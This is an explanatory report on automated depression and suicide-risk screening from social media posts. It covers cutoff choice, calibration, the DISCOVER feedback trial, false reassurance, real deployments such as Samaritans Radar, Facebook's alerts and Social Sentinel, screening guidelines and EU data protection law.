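Each cutoff results in the least total harm under one of the three assumptions. The usual cutoff of 10 is the best of the three if a miss is between about 6 and 47 times as bad as a false alarm. The right ratio depends on what follows the result. A false alarm probably does little harm if it leads to an unobtrusive link to a helpline, but it could do a great deal if it leads to a police visit.

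The choice of cutoff also depends on prevalence. *Screening for Depression in the General Population* compares two cutoffs on the CES-D, another depression questionnaire, in 10,000 people, 10% of whom are depressed. A cutoff of 16 finds 870 cases with 2,700 false alarms, and a cutoff of 20 finds 830 with 1,980. The higher cutoff avoids 18 false alarms for each additional case it misses. At 5% prevalence, with the same accuracy, it would avoid 38, so the argument for the higher cutoff would be about twice as strong.

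Researchers often avoid deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm by choosing the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. At prevalence p, this is equivalent to assuming that a miss is (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm, even though the index looks neutral because it gives the two error rates equal weight. The ratio is 19 at 5% prevalence and 9 at 10%, but there's no reason why a missed case should become about half as serious because depression is twice as common. *Clarification of the cut-off score for Zung's self-rating depression scale* similarly objects that such methods ignore both prevalence and the relative seriousness of the two errors.

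A cutoff can also appear optimal by chance. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* warns against relying on cutoffs from single small studies and notes that clinicians may have good reasons to prioritize sensitivity or specificity.

According to *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019), the eRisk organisers set a penalty of 1 for a miss and 0.129 for a false alarm, so a miss counted about eight times as much. They based the 0.129 on the share of depressed users in the test set, not on any estimate of harm. Under this scoring, flagging all 401 users after one post each would have given a total penalty of about 46, compared with 52 for flagging nobody.

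The measure also penalised late alarms. Once a system had processed many more posts than a set limit, such as 5 or 50, even a correct alarm was penalised nearly as heavily as a miss. This encourages developers to build systems that raise alarms on little evidence. The organisers released posts in batches. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) found that for users with about ten or more posts per batch, even an alarm after the first batch was too late under the limit of 5.

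### Checking the tool where it is used

Many classifiers report their score as a probability. The probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, 20% of the people who receive a score of 20% are depressed. A model trained mostly on examples from depressed people will give probabilities that are far too high when it is used on the general public.

If only the prevalence differs, the correction is simple:

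new odds = model's odds × (odds of depression in the new group / odds in the training data)

Suppose a model trained on data with DepSign's 72% prevalence of depression gives someone an 80% chance of being depressed, or odds of 4 to 1. In a population with 5% prevalence, the corrected odds are 4 × (0.0526 / 2.571), or 0.082, which is a probability of about 8%. The correction assumes that depressed people write the same way in the training data and the population, and that non-depressed people do too, which is often not true.

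Even the PHQ-9's accuracy varies between populations. In *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) analysed a national health survey in which 788 of 8,301 American adults (9.5%) scored 10 or more. If the specificity had been 85%, about 15% would have scored that high even if none of them were depressed, so the specificity in this group must have been higher, at least 90%. Köse and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because validation studies often recruit people at higher risk of depression.

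The PHQ-9's alarms could therefore be more reliable in the public than the 23% calculated earlier. If 5% of the adults in the American survey were depressed and the questionnaire found 85% of them, about 45% of its alarms were right. But its sensitivity may also differ. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* compared the PHQ-9 with interviews for 676 patients with chronic illnesses in South Africa. At a cutoff of 10, its specificity was 96.5%, but its sensitivity was 41.6%, so it missed about 45 of 77 depressed patients. With that sensitivity, 22% of the alarms in the American survey would have been right.

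*Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compared the questionnaire with interviews in a survey of the German general population. It used a stricter scoring rule that requires a specific pattern of symptoms instead of a total score. The interviews confirmed 54.5% of the cases that the questionnaire identified, but the questionnaire identified only 37.9% of the cases found in interviews. The interviews were fully structured, which makes them less reliable, so some of the questionnaire's apparent errors may have been errors in the interviews.

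For a classifier of posts, a local check would mean interviewing a random sample of the platform's users, including people it hadn't flagged. Köse and colleagues recommend this kind of two-step design for surveys. Estimating the number of missed cases takes many interviews because so few unflagged users are depressed. In the example with the text screener at 5% prevalence, 500 interviews with unflagged users would find about ten depressed people. The 95% interval for the share of unflagged users who are depressed would then be about 1% to 3.6%, or about 70 to 265 missed cases among all 7,275. Interviewing only flagged users would cost less, but it wouldn't measure how many depressed people had received an all-clear.

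## What do wrong results do to the people who receive them?

The best trials tested feedback on online questionnaires rather than on social media posts. After people filled in the questionnaire, software told some of them their result. Telling people they had screened positive did little measurable good or harm, although one version of the feedback in a German trial may have temporarily increased suicidal thoughts.

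Some of what the questionnaire trials found should carry over to screening from posts, because in both cases an automated message tells someone that they may be depressed and nobody is there to explain it. But someone flagged by a questionnaire has reported symptoms, even if an interview later finds no depressive disorder. A classifier can flag someone who has no symptoms, such as a football fan complaining about a defeat, and the questionnaire trials included nobody like that.

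### The DISCOVER trial

The German trial is DISCOVER, which Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)*, first reported. The researchers advertised a study on stress and psychological well-being, and 4,878 adults completed the PHQ-9. Of these, 1,178 scored 10 or more and had no diagnosis of depression or treatment for it in the past year. A computer assigned them at random to three groups:

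- **No feedback** (391 people): a thank-you message only.
- **Plain feedback** (393): a message that they had significant depressive symptoms, advice to see a health professional, a link for making an appointment, and information about depression and its treatment.
- **Tailored feedback** (394): the same content adapted to each person, for example by naming the symptoms they had reported.

In every group, anyone who reported suicidal thoughts on more than half the days also saw a screen urging them to get help.

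Sikorski's 2025 dissertation, *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback*, summarizes the trial's results. After six months, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by an average of 3.4 points without feedback, 3.5 with plain feedback and 3.7 with tailored feedback. Differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72), and the trial was large enough to make an average benefit of much more than one point unlikely. Feedback didn't clearly lead more people into care either. In the group without feedback, 25% had newly started psychotherapy or antidepressants, compared with 29% with plain feedback and 28% with tailored feedback.

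Scores probably fell in all three groups partly because people joined the trial when they were feeling bad, and many would have improved anyway. Answering the questions may also have helped, but DISCOVER couldn't test this because everyone answered them.

Feedback may have had little effect because 86% of participants already thought, before they got any result, that they were or might be depressed. A flag based on someone's posts could come as more of a surprise, which could help or harm them.

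An average effect near zero could also occur if feedback helped some people and harmed others. Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, looked for such groups among 946 participants. They used half of the data to train a model to predict how feedback would change each person's depression score, based on their symptoms, beliefs and background. In the other half, the predictions didn't reliably identify people who did better or worse with feedback. The analysis covered only depression scores after six months, so it could have missed distress that passed within days or weeks.

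### Suicidal thoughts after a positive result

Sikorski and colleagues searched the DISCOVER trial's data for harms. They included the 948 participants who had some follow-up data and hadn't broken the trial's rules, for instance by never opening their feedback. The table shows how many of them got worse.

| What got worse | When | Plain feedback | Tailored feedback | No feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
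| Depression | 1 month | 5.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| | 6 months | 4.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Concern about symptoms | 1 month | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| | 6 months | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1 month | **12.3%** | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| | 6 months | 10.5% | 13.1% | 9.4% |

For suicidal thoughts, "worse" meant moving up at least one step on the PHQ-9's last question, for example from "not at all" to "several days". That question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. When they joined, 48% of participants already had such thoughts on at least several days.

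Only the figure in bold differs significantly from that of the group without feedback. Plain feedback nearly doubled the risk that suicidal thoughts would worsen within a month (relative risk 1.92, 95% interval 1.14 to 3.24). If the effect is real, plain feedback made suicidal thoughts worse for about one extra person in 17, though the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 10 to one in 75.

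Chance is a serious alternative explanation. Sikorski and colleagues made 16 comparisons and didn't correct for the number. If feedback had no effect on anything and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one result as striking as this one (p = 0.014) would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁶ = 20%

The comparisons overlap, so this is only a rough guide. Sikorski and colleagues left out the correction because they thought missing a real harm was worse than reporting a false one. That is sensible in a safety analysis, but another trial then needs to confirm the result.

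These results don't show that tailored feedback is safe. Its rate of 8.1% wasn't significantly higher than the 6.4% without feedback, but it wasn't significantly lower than the 12.3% with plain feedback either (p is about 0.09 in a simple comparison). After six months, the tailored group had the highest rate of the three, though this too could be chance. Sikorski and colleagues have no good explanation for why only plain feedback would do harm, because the two groups used their feedback about equally.

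Missing data add some doubt. When the researchers assumed that everyone who had dropped out had got worse, the relative risk fell to 1.26 and was no longer significant. That assumption is extreme, and the other checks supported the original result.

Evidence from other screening settings is mixed. Sikorski's dissertation describes an observational study by Jacobson and colleagues (2022), in which people were more likely to make web searches with suicidal intent after online screening that referred them to in-person care. It also describes a trial in German primary care by Löwe and colleagues (2024), which found no sign that feedback made patients more suicidal. Unlike someone who gets a message about their posts late at night, those patients were in a doctor's waiting room and could discuss the result with someone straight away.

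Most of the DISCOVER results were correct, so the rise in suicidal thoughts isn't specifically an effect of wrong ones. Telephone interviews a few days after the screening found no major depressive disorder in 306 of the 820 people reached (37%). The study detected no difference between the effect of feedback on these false positives and its effect on the others, but each study group had only about 100 false positives. If plain feedback had doubled their risk of worse suicidal thoughts from 6% to 12%, groups of this size would have shown a significant difference only about a third of the time.

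### Unneeded diagnoses and treatment

Critics of online screening worry that a false alarm will lead to a wrong diagnosis, and then to unnecessary pills or therapy. DISCOVER tested this by asking participants six months later whether they had received a diagnosis or started treatment. The table covers only the false positives and is calculated from the paper's counts.

| False positives | Plain feedback | Tailored feedback | No feedback |
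| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 102 | 95 | 109 |
| Diagnosed with depression or burnout | 13 (13%) | 11 (12%) | 11 (10%) |
| Started psychotherapy or antidepressants | 19 (19%) | 21 (22%) | 24 (22%) |

*Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?* (Klee, Sikorski and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for 871 participants. Based on these counts, about one in nine of the people with false positive results received a diagnosis and one in five started treatment, compared with 31% of the people with confirmed depression who started treatment. The paper gives much lower rates for false positives, 3.5% to 4.9% for diagnosis and 7.2% to 8.3% for treatment, because it divides by everyone interviewed, including the people who really were depressed.

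Feedback doesn't seem to be why false positives started treatment, because those who received none started it just as often. Some of the treatment may also have been appropriate. The participants had a lot of anxiety on average, some may have become depressed in the months after the interview, and the questions also covered burnout diagnoses and treatment for other conditions.

The numbers are too small to support Sikorski and colleagues' claim that their results "refute" the criticism about misdiagnosis and mistreatment. The relative risk of a wrong diagnosis with plain feedback was 1.30, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 2.86, so plain feedback could have cut the risk by two-fifths or nearly tripled it. For unneeded treatment, the interval runs from roughly half the risk to a 56% increase. People who seek out a depression test may also be more willing to act on the result than people who signed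 up for a study about stress.

Kreis, König and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, found no significant difference between the groups in costs or quality of life among 1,012 DISCOVER participants. Costs, which included health care and lost work, might have risen if false alarms had sent many people to doctors unnecessarily. But even a fairly large difference would have been hard to detect because costs varied so much between people. At the start, the average was €4,528 and the standard deviation was €10,734.

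The German health system covers psychotherapy. Where treatment is harder to get, a false alarm might lead to less unneeded care but more worry about finding and paying for it.

### Distress, stigma and self-labelling

DISCOVER is weaker evidence on distress. Its closest measure was concern about symptoms, scored from 0 to 10 using two questions. A person counted as worse if their score rose by at least 3.1 points. The average starting score was 7, and nobody who started at 7 or above could rise that far. Probably about half of the participants could not have counted as worse, however much the result upset them. The first follow-up was also a month later, when an initial shock might have passed.

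After six months, interviewers asked participants whether the trial had had any negative effects on them. Only nine people reported any, four in each of the two feedback groups and one in the group without feedback. These people described the trial as emotionally burdensome, or said it had brought back distressing memories or left them feeling helpless. This suggests that lasting distress was rare, but some participants may have forgotten brief distress by then or preferred not to mention it to a stranger on the phone.

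Sikorski also reports longer interviews with 26 participants. Many described a first shock that gave way to relief, because they now had an explanation for how they felt or no longer thought they were imagining it. A few had intense distress and painful memories, which they blamed on the questions, not on the feedback. Screening from posts involves no questions, so it would avoid that source of distress. It would also lose something people valued, since many said that answering the questions made them notice symptoms they had denied or played down. The interviewees had chosen to take part, so the interviews can't show how common any of these reactions is.

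Sikorski and colleagues describe it as well established that false positives in breast cancer screening may increase anxiety and distress. The size of the effect may be different in depression screening, because a possible cancer is frightening in a different way from possible depression.

Another proposed harm is self-labelling, in which someone comes to think of themselves as a depressed person because of a test result. In the study of illness beliefs, participants were asked just after the questionnaire, before any feedback, whether they could imagine that they were currently suffering from depression. Of those who answered "yes", 36% started treatment within six months, compared with 20% of those who answered "no" or "maybe". The link remained after Klee, Sikorski and colleagues adjusted for symptom severity and the result of the diagnostic interview.

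People who believe they are depressed are more likely to seek treatment, which is good if they're right. If a false alarm convinces someone that they are depressed, it could lead to treatment they don't need. But feedback didn't clearly increase treatment in DISCOVER, and some of the interviewed participants rejected the idea that they were depressed. It would help to know how often feedback changed people's minds, but Sikorski lists that analysis as a next step.

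The DISCOVER trial didn't measure stigma. Only the participant saw the result, so other people were unlikely to treat them differently because of it. Others might see a label attached to a public post, and the trial can't show what effect that would have.

### An earlier trial in Australia

Batterham and colleagues (2016) ran an earlier trial that included people with negative results as well as positive ones. They recruited 2,773 Australian adults through Facebook and screened them for either depression or social anxiety. Half of the participants then saw their result on a traffic light image, as "low risk", "at risk" or "high risk", with advice to match. The other half got only general advice on where to find help.

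Three months later, feedback had not significantly changed how many people used professional help for their mental health, either overall or in the depression version. In the social anxiety version, people who had received feedback used slightly less help than those who had not. Depression scores didn't differ significantly.

The trial is weak evidence that feedback is harmless, because only 32% of participants completed the follow-up, and those who had received feedback were less likely to complete it. If the people most upset by their result dropped out, the trial would not have recorded their distress. Many participants were already using mental health services, so the result may not have changed much for them.

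Its three risk levels resemble the three severity labels in DepSign. People who scored 10 to 19 on the PHQ-9 were rated "at risk" and got a list of treatments and online programmes. Only the "high risk" message specifically encouraged people to see a GP or mental health professional. With a scheme like this, a severely depressed person rated one level too low would not get that advice.

### False reassurance

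DISCOVER can't measure false reassurance because it enrolled only people who screened positive. The Australian trial comes closer, because it told people with low scores for depression or social anxiety that they were unlikely to be experiencing that condition. Among all the low-risk participants, feedback made no significant difference to the use of professional help (p = 0.13). Their intentions to seek help differed between the groups (p = 0.036), but the test doesn't show in which direction, and it was one of many. Most of these people were probably right to feel reassured, so even a strong effect on the few who were wrongly cleared would hardly have shown up.

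Researchers have studied false reassurance more directly in cancer screening. Bowel screening programmes in Britain tested stool samples for hidden blood, and some people developed cancer after a negative result. Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, interviewed 26 of them. They had taken the result as an "all clear". When symptoms appeared, most didn't suspect cancer, and many never thought about the test. Some of those who did think about it used the result to play down their symptoms. One woman had attributed hers to a small tear and reasoned that the screening would have found anything worse.

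Some of the 26 interviewees said outright that the result had contributed to their delay in seeing a doctor. It wasn't clearly the main cause, since people also put off appointments to care for a spouse or go on holiday. All of the interviewees had cancer and had been screened, so the study can't show whether they waited longer than they would have without a test.

There was some evidence that people were more likely to think about their result if the test was recent. Bowel screening takes place every two years, but software that monitors posts could issue a new all-clear every week. If recent results reassure people more, such frequent all-clears could make false reassurance a bigger problem.

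People may not expect a negative result to affect them. *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* reports focus groups in which participants could see how such a result might delay a visit to the doctor, but mostly expected this of other people. They thought they might watch a symptom for a while but would still go if it persisted.

Someone who checks their own posts because they feel low is more like a patient who goes to the doctor with a symptom than a healthy person invited for a routine test. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of patients who had gone to a doctor with symptoms and heard that they didn't have cancer. Fifteen of the studies linked reassurance to later delays in seeking help. In a survey of 3,005 women with breast symptoms, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a lump,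 given by 15.7%, was having seen a doctor about it before.

The biggest difference in the review was among 242 patients with bowel cancer. Diagnosis took 10.2 months for those first diagnosed with something else, compared with 2.4 months for the others. Reassurance can't explain all of this gap, because some of the delay came from doctors, and the cancers that doctors miss at first are often hard to recognise.

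Ten of the studies also described patients who felt that a doctor had dismissed them and put off going back because they didn't want to look like hypochondriacs. This seems a particular danger in depression. Several of the people Sikorski interviewed had trivialised their symptoms for a long time, and were relieved when the screening confirmed that the problem was real. A false all-clear could instead convince someone that they are just weak or lazy.

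That is a guess, though, and the evidence for it is weak. Most of the 19 studies were small, looked back after the diagnosis and had no control group. Findings about cancer also may not apply to depression. A tumour can grow without symptoms, while people with depression usually feel that something is wrong, which may make them less willing to trust a negative result.

A better trial would randomly assign people who screen negative to see their result or not, interview all of them to find those who are depressed, and track how long the depressed participants take to get help. The trial would have to be large, because if 2% of negative results were wrong, it would need 10,000 participants to include 200 who were depressed.

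### Being screened without being asked

The DISCOVER participants hadn't asked for a depression test, but they had agreed to answer questions about their mental health and knew that some of them would get feedback. The result was therefore only partly unsolicited, and 95% of those offered feedback opened it. Using software to screen posts that people wrote for their friends is a much bigger intrusion.

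Some of the people Sikorski interviewed were glad of "being seen", but they had just described their own symptoms. The same message may make someone feel watched if they learn that it came from a program analysing their posts about their divorce. If the program is also wrong about them, they may become more careful about what they write.

Neither DISCOVER nor the Australian trial asked participants how they would feel about this. The people who would object most are also unlikely to volunteer for a mental health study, so the calm reactions in these trials don't show that everyone else would consent.

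## What happens when flags reach clinicians, platforms and institutions?

Organisations that have acted on flags from people's posts were mostly looking for suicide risk or threats of violence, not depression. In the cases where someone counted, many or nearly all of the alerts were irrelevant. The published figures cover only the alerts, so they don't show how many people in danger the software missed.

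Suicide risk and depression overlap, but most depressed people aren't about to attempt suicide. Imminent attempts are much rarer than depression, which makes false alarms harder to avoid, although some people say plainly that they are about to make one. Suicide-risk cases are therefore better evidence of what institutions do with a flag than of how accurate severity labels are.

### Samaritans Radar

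Samaritans, a British charity for people in emotional distress, launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter tool, on 29 October 2014. Users signed up to monitor the accounts they followed. The software searched those accounts' tweets for a list of words and phrases that might mean someone was struggling to cope. When it found one, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

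Samaritans didn't notify the people whose tweets it scanned or ask for their consent. Many Twitter users objected, including people with mental health problems who relied on the site for support. They feared that people would censor their tweets and that bullies could use the alerts to find out when someone was vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the tool after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

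Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded that Samaritans Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), a post on a data protection blog, reproduces the regulator's letter. Samaritans had argued that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. The ICO replied that an email from a respected charity suggesting that someone may be in trouble carries much more weight than the tweet alone, and that some of the people flagged weren't in distress at all.

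In its letter, the ICO also mentioned media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, without explaining where the figure came from. The charity had tested the tool on a large number of people, but most had some connection to the project and many were keen for it to succeed.

### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook's system has run for much longer. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, describes how it worked at the time:

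1. Classifiers scored a post and the comments under it by how closely they resembled earlier confirmed cases. A comment like "Tell me where you are" suggested more urgency than "Call anytime".
2. A random forest combined these scores with the time and day of the post, because the early hours and Sundays can be riskier.
3. If the result was high enough, a trained employee reviewed the post.
4. The employee could show the author helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend or, if the danger seemed imminent, call the local authorities.

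Early versions of the system flagged too many harmless posts, such as "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". The engineers improved it by training it on posts that other users had reported as worrying but reviewers had judged safe. These were much more useful than random posts about holidays because they contained the same alarming words as the real cases.

Facebook counted a case as "confirmed" when a reviewer found it convincing. It told the *New York Times* that, for privacy reasons, it didn't track the outcomes of its calls to the police. Its labels therefore had the same weakness as DepSign's, since they recorded readers' judgments of a post rather than the author's actual condition.

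The number of police referrals has grown a lot. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reports over 100 welfare checks (visits to see whether someone is safe) in one month. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) gives a figure of 3,500 reports in twelve months, or about ten a day, not counting cases that users had reported. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that Facebook and Instagram made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, or about 52 a day. Meta doesn't say how many of these began with software rather than a user's report, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. None of these numbers measures how often the person was really in danger.

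The only outside evidence on outcomes is a handful of police reports. The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) obtained four:

- In South Carolina, Facebook gave police the location of a man who was streaming a suicide attempt. Two other callers hadn't known where he was. Officers found him and took him to hospital.
- In Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after another police department had raised the alarm. The man had already died.
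- In Georgia, officers had already found a teenager at home when Facebook called. She survived.
- In Ohio, a woman had posted that she was walking home to kill herself. When an officer found her, she denied having suicidal thoughts. He didn't believe her and told her that she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in police custody.

Facebook clearly helped in South Carolina. The Ohio case is harder to judge, because people who are suicidal sometimes deny it, and the newspaper doesn't report what the hospital found. Three of the four cases involved live videos, so they provide little evidence of how well the software handled written posts.

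A visit from the police can be dangerous. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes researchers Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who report that American police killed 1,362 people with mental health problems between 2015 and August 2020, 23% of all the people they killed. That total covers every kind of police encounter, so it doesn't measure the risk of a welfare check, but it explains why critics worry about sending armed officers to people in distress.

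Facebook users could avoid the scoring only if they stopped posting or deleted their accounts. The company didn't use the system in the European Union, where data protection law is stricter.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since started alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm (*New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*, 2026). In July 2026 it added alerts about teenagers' conversations with its chatbot. An employee checks each flagged conversation first, but Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that this will cause some false alarms. That may be reasonable for suicide risk, but it depends on how parents react, and Meta hasn't published any results on that. These systems process searches and private chats, not public posts.

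### Scanning students' posts

Two former university police chiefs launched Social Sentinel in 2015 to scan social media for threats of suicide and violence, and sold it to American schools and colleges. According to a case study from the University of Notre Dame, the software searched about a billion posts a day for more than 450,000 words and phrases.

The Dallas Morning News' *The Black Box* (2022) identified 38 colleges that had used the monitoring software Social Sentinel. Four of the colleges released the text of their alerts, which contained more than 4,200 posts from 2015 to 2019. The reporters found no serious, imminent threat of violence or self-harm in any of the posts. The flagged posts included one about a fishing tournament with a spear gun as a prize, one about a pop song that mentioned shooting stars, and a joke about Hamburger Helper.

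If those posts are typical, at most about one alert in 1,400 would have involved such a threat (the 95% upper limit for zero cases in 4,200 is roughly 3/4,200). The reporters had only the text, so they could have missed someone who was in danger but didn't sound like it.

College officials' own estimates were nearly as bad. An administrator at North Carolina A&T thought that 90% of the alerts were false positives. The police chief at the University of North Texas estimated that 99.9% needed no action, but still defended the system. One useful alert in a thousand might be worth having if it saves a life and the other 999 take a few seconds each, but people stop reading them. Kennesaw State University viewed only 34% of its alerts between April and September 2020, so a genuine one would probably have gone unread.

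There is little evidence of benefit. A former police chief at Florida State University credited the service with saving a student's life, but he had appeared in the company's marketing, and the university wouldn't discuss the case. None of the colleges the reporters asked could name a student whom an alert had saved. The company's chief executive said the service had stopped students from harming themselves but gave no examples from a college campus.

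In 2018 an employee at Arizona State University noticed worrying tweets by a student who had become depressed and left the football team. Campus police entered his details into Social Sentinel, which flagged a tweet about buying a gun and shooting up the stadium. More than 60 officers came to the building where he was staying, and he spent nearly seven months in jail before pleading guilty to a lesser charge. The police never found a gun. He says he was trying to describe his past suicidal thoughts. The tweet was a good reason to worry, so the flag wasn't simply a false alarm, but he may have needed psychiatric care and was instead treated as a terrorist suspect.

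An earlier investigation by The Dallas Morning News found that some colleges that bought the software to protect students' mental health had also used it to monitor protesters.

Many American schools now use software that instead scans what students write on school accounts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that one such product, Gaggle, produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. Over 200 of the alerts came from homework. One student says it flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The officials also say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which would make it far more useful than Social Sentinel.

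In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Nobody has published how many of those children needed to be in hospital. A lawyer told Lurye that many children remember being held for an examination as traumatic. A false alarm that leads to an unnecessary hospitalisation is far more serious than anything that happened in the questionnaire trials.

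### What can a clinician do with a flag?

These systems mostly sent their alerts to friends, company reviewers, police officers and school staff. A clinician would have more options, but the flag would only be a reason to start an assessment.

The clinician would still have to ask about everything that posts leave out, including how long the symptoms have lasted and whether the person is suicidal. A flag is more useful if it comes with the posts that triggered it and their dates. A note such as "wrote about not sleeping on nine nights since 3 May" gives the clinician something more specific to ask about than the label "severely depressed".

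All of this takes time. The table shows how much work the hypothetical text screener from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.75, would create among 10,000 users, 5% of them depressed, if each assessment took 30 minutes. It also shows two alternatives that use the PHQ-9, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85.

| Method | People who fill in a PHQ-9 | Full assessments | Depressed people found | Hours of assessment per person found |
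| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text screener only | 0 | 2,725 | 350 | 3.9 |
| Text screener, then PHQ-9 for those flagged | 2,725 | 654 | 298 | 1.1 |
| PHQ-9 for everyone | 10,000 | 1,850 | 425 | 2.2 |

Sending every flagged person straight to a clinician is the worst of the three options because it takes the most time and finds fewer depressed people than giving everyone a questionnaire. Following up the flags with a PHQ-9 saves about three-quarters of the clinicians' time but misses another 52 depressed people.

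The second row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. Both may well wrongly flag someone who is anxious or grieving. It also assumes that everyone who is flagged agrees to fill in a questionnaire, but some will be too annoyed or alarmed to do so.

Clinicians may also trust the score too much. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested this with a related decision in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They gave 220 clinicians short descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Each clinician saw some cases without advice and others with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong, and the type of explanation accompanying the recommendations varied. The researchers then compared the clinicians'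 choices with those of an expert panel.

The recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy overall. Wrong recommendations made it significantly worse when they came with a short, easily understood explanation. A plausible explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing, even though developers often add explanations to help clinicians notice mistakes.

Choosing a drug for a patient known to be depressed is a different task from deciding whether someone is depressed, and the patients were hypothetical. A clinician talking to a real patient can discover that the software is wrong, but a score could still influence which questions they ask. They might interpret ordinary tiredness as a symptom after seeing "severe", or not ask about suicide after seeing "not depressed".

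Clinicians could reduce this risk by recording their own judgement before they see the score. This works at a routine appointment, but not at one prompted by the flag. In that case, the clinician could at least see the posts without the severity label.

### Should anyone screen for depression?

Health authorities disagree about whether to screen for depression, even with a good questionnaire. The United States Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel, recommends it for all adults. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) gives screening a B grade, which MDedge explains as moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. According to Spotlight PA (2026), most private insurers must cover services with an A or B grade at no cost to the patient.

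The recommendation still stands, but OPB's *RFK Jr. fires leaders of group that sets guidelines* (2026) reports that the US health secretary dismissed the panel's leaders in May 2026. By July, four of the panel's planned meetings had not taken place, and it couldn't publish some recommendations, including an update on depression around childbirth.

The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care came to the opposite conclusion in October 2025, strongly recommending against giving every adult a questionnaire with a cutoff score. Its *Depression in Adults (update)* bases this recommendation on three randomised trials, with American heart patients, British patients with osteoarthritis and Chinese mothers two months after giving birth. One trial found that screening probably makes little or no difference to depressive symptoms or quality of life, and the results of the other two were very uncertain.

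The Canadian task force also estimates that if a clinic gave 100 patients the PHQ-9, the questionnaire would correctly flag nine, wrongly flag 13 and miss two. Assessing the 13 takes time away from patients who already have a diagnosis and are waiting for treatment. The task force rates its evidence as very uncertain, but it makes a strong recommendation against such screening because screening would certainly use resources and has no demonstrated benefit. The task force still wants doctors to ask patients how they are and to look out for symptoms.

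The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) also advises against screening for depression, and its last review, in 2020, left that advice unchanged. UK NSC's *Depression* lists four reasons: the test would wrongly identify many people, screening may not reduce the harm from depression, treating mild depression may not prevent severe depression, and it isn't clear how well the health service identifies and manages depression now.

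A new evidence search by UK NSC (2026) changed little. It found three studies of whether screening improves health. In one, screened people from the general population were slightly less likely to enter a psychiatric hospital, but no less likely to die by suicide. The other two found little or no difference in quality of life. The search found no studies on whether treating the mild cases that screening detects improves outcomes. The committee consulted on these findings until 3 August 2026. At its June meeting, it also repeated its advice against screening for mental health conditions during and after pregnancy, because the available tests don't predict illness well.

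Much of the disagreement is about which trials should count as evidence. The Canadian task force used only trials that isolated the effect of screening. The American panel also considered programmes that combined screening with extra support, such as staff training or organised follow-up care. These programmes can help patients, but much of the benefit may come from the extra support. The DISCOVER trial fits the Canadian view, since telling people their result without offering any care made no measurable difference to their depression.

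The British and Canadian objections apply even more strongly to screening from posts, which is less accurate and further removed from treatment. The American recommendation also offers little support for this kind of screening. The USPSTF found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk, which is what Facebook and Social Sentinel set out to do.

### What does the law allow?

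In the European Union, a depression label is health data, even if software inferred it from a post that doesn't mention health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing health data unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information counts as sensitive even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly, and in 2023 that this protection applies whether or not the information is correct, so it covers false depression labels too.

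The clearest exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. That arguably includes a tweet saying "I have depression", but someone who tweets about a bad night's sleep hasn't published a depression score. The ICO made a similar point about Radar under an older law. A third exception allows data to be used to protect someone's life, but only if the person is unable to consent. The GDPR has separate rules for research, so a university may be able to study posts that a company couldn't use to screen people.

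The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and requires organisations to assess the risks before starting any high-risk processing. Samaritans never carried out a full privacy assessment for Radar.

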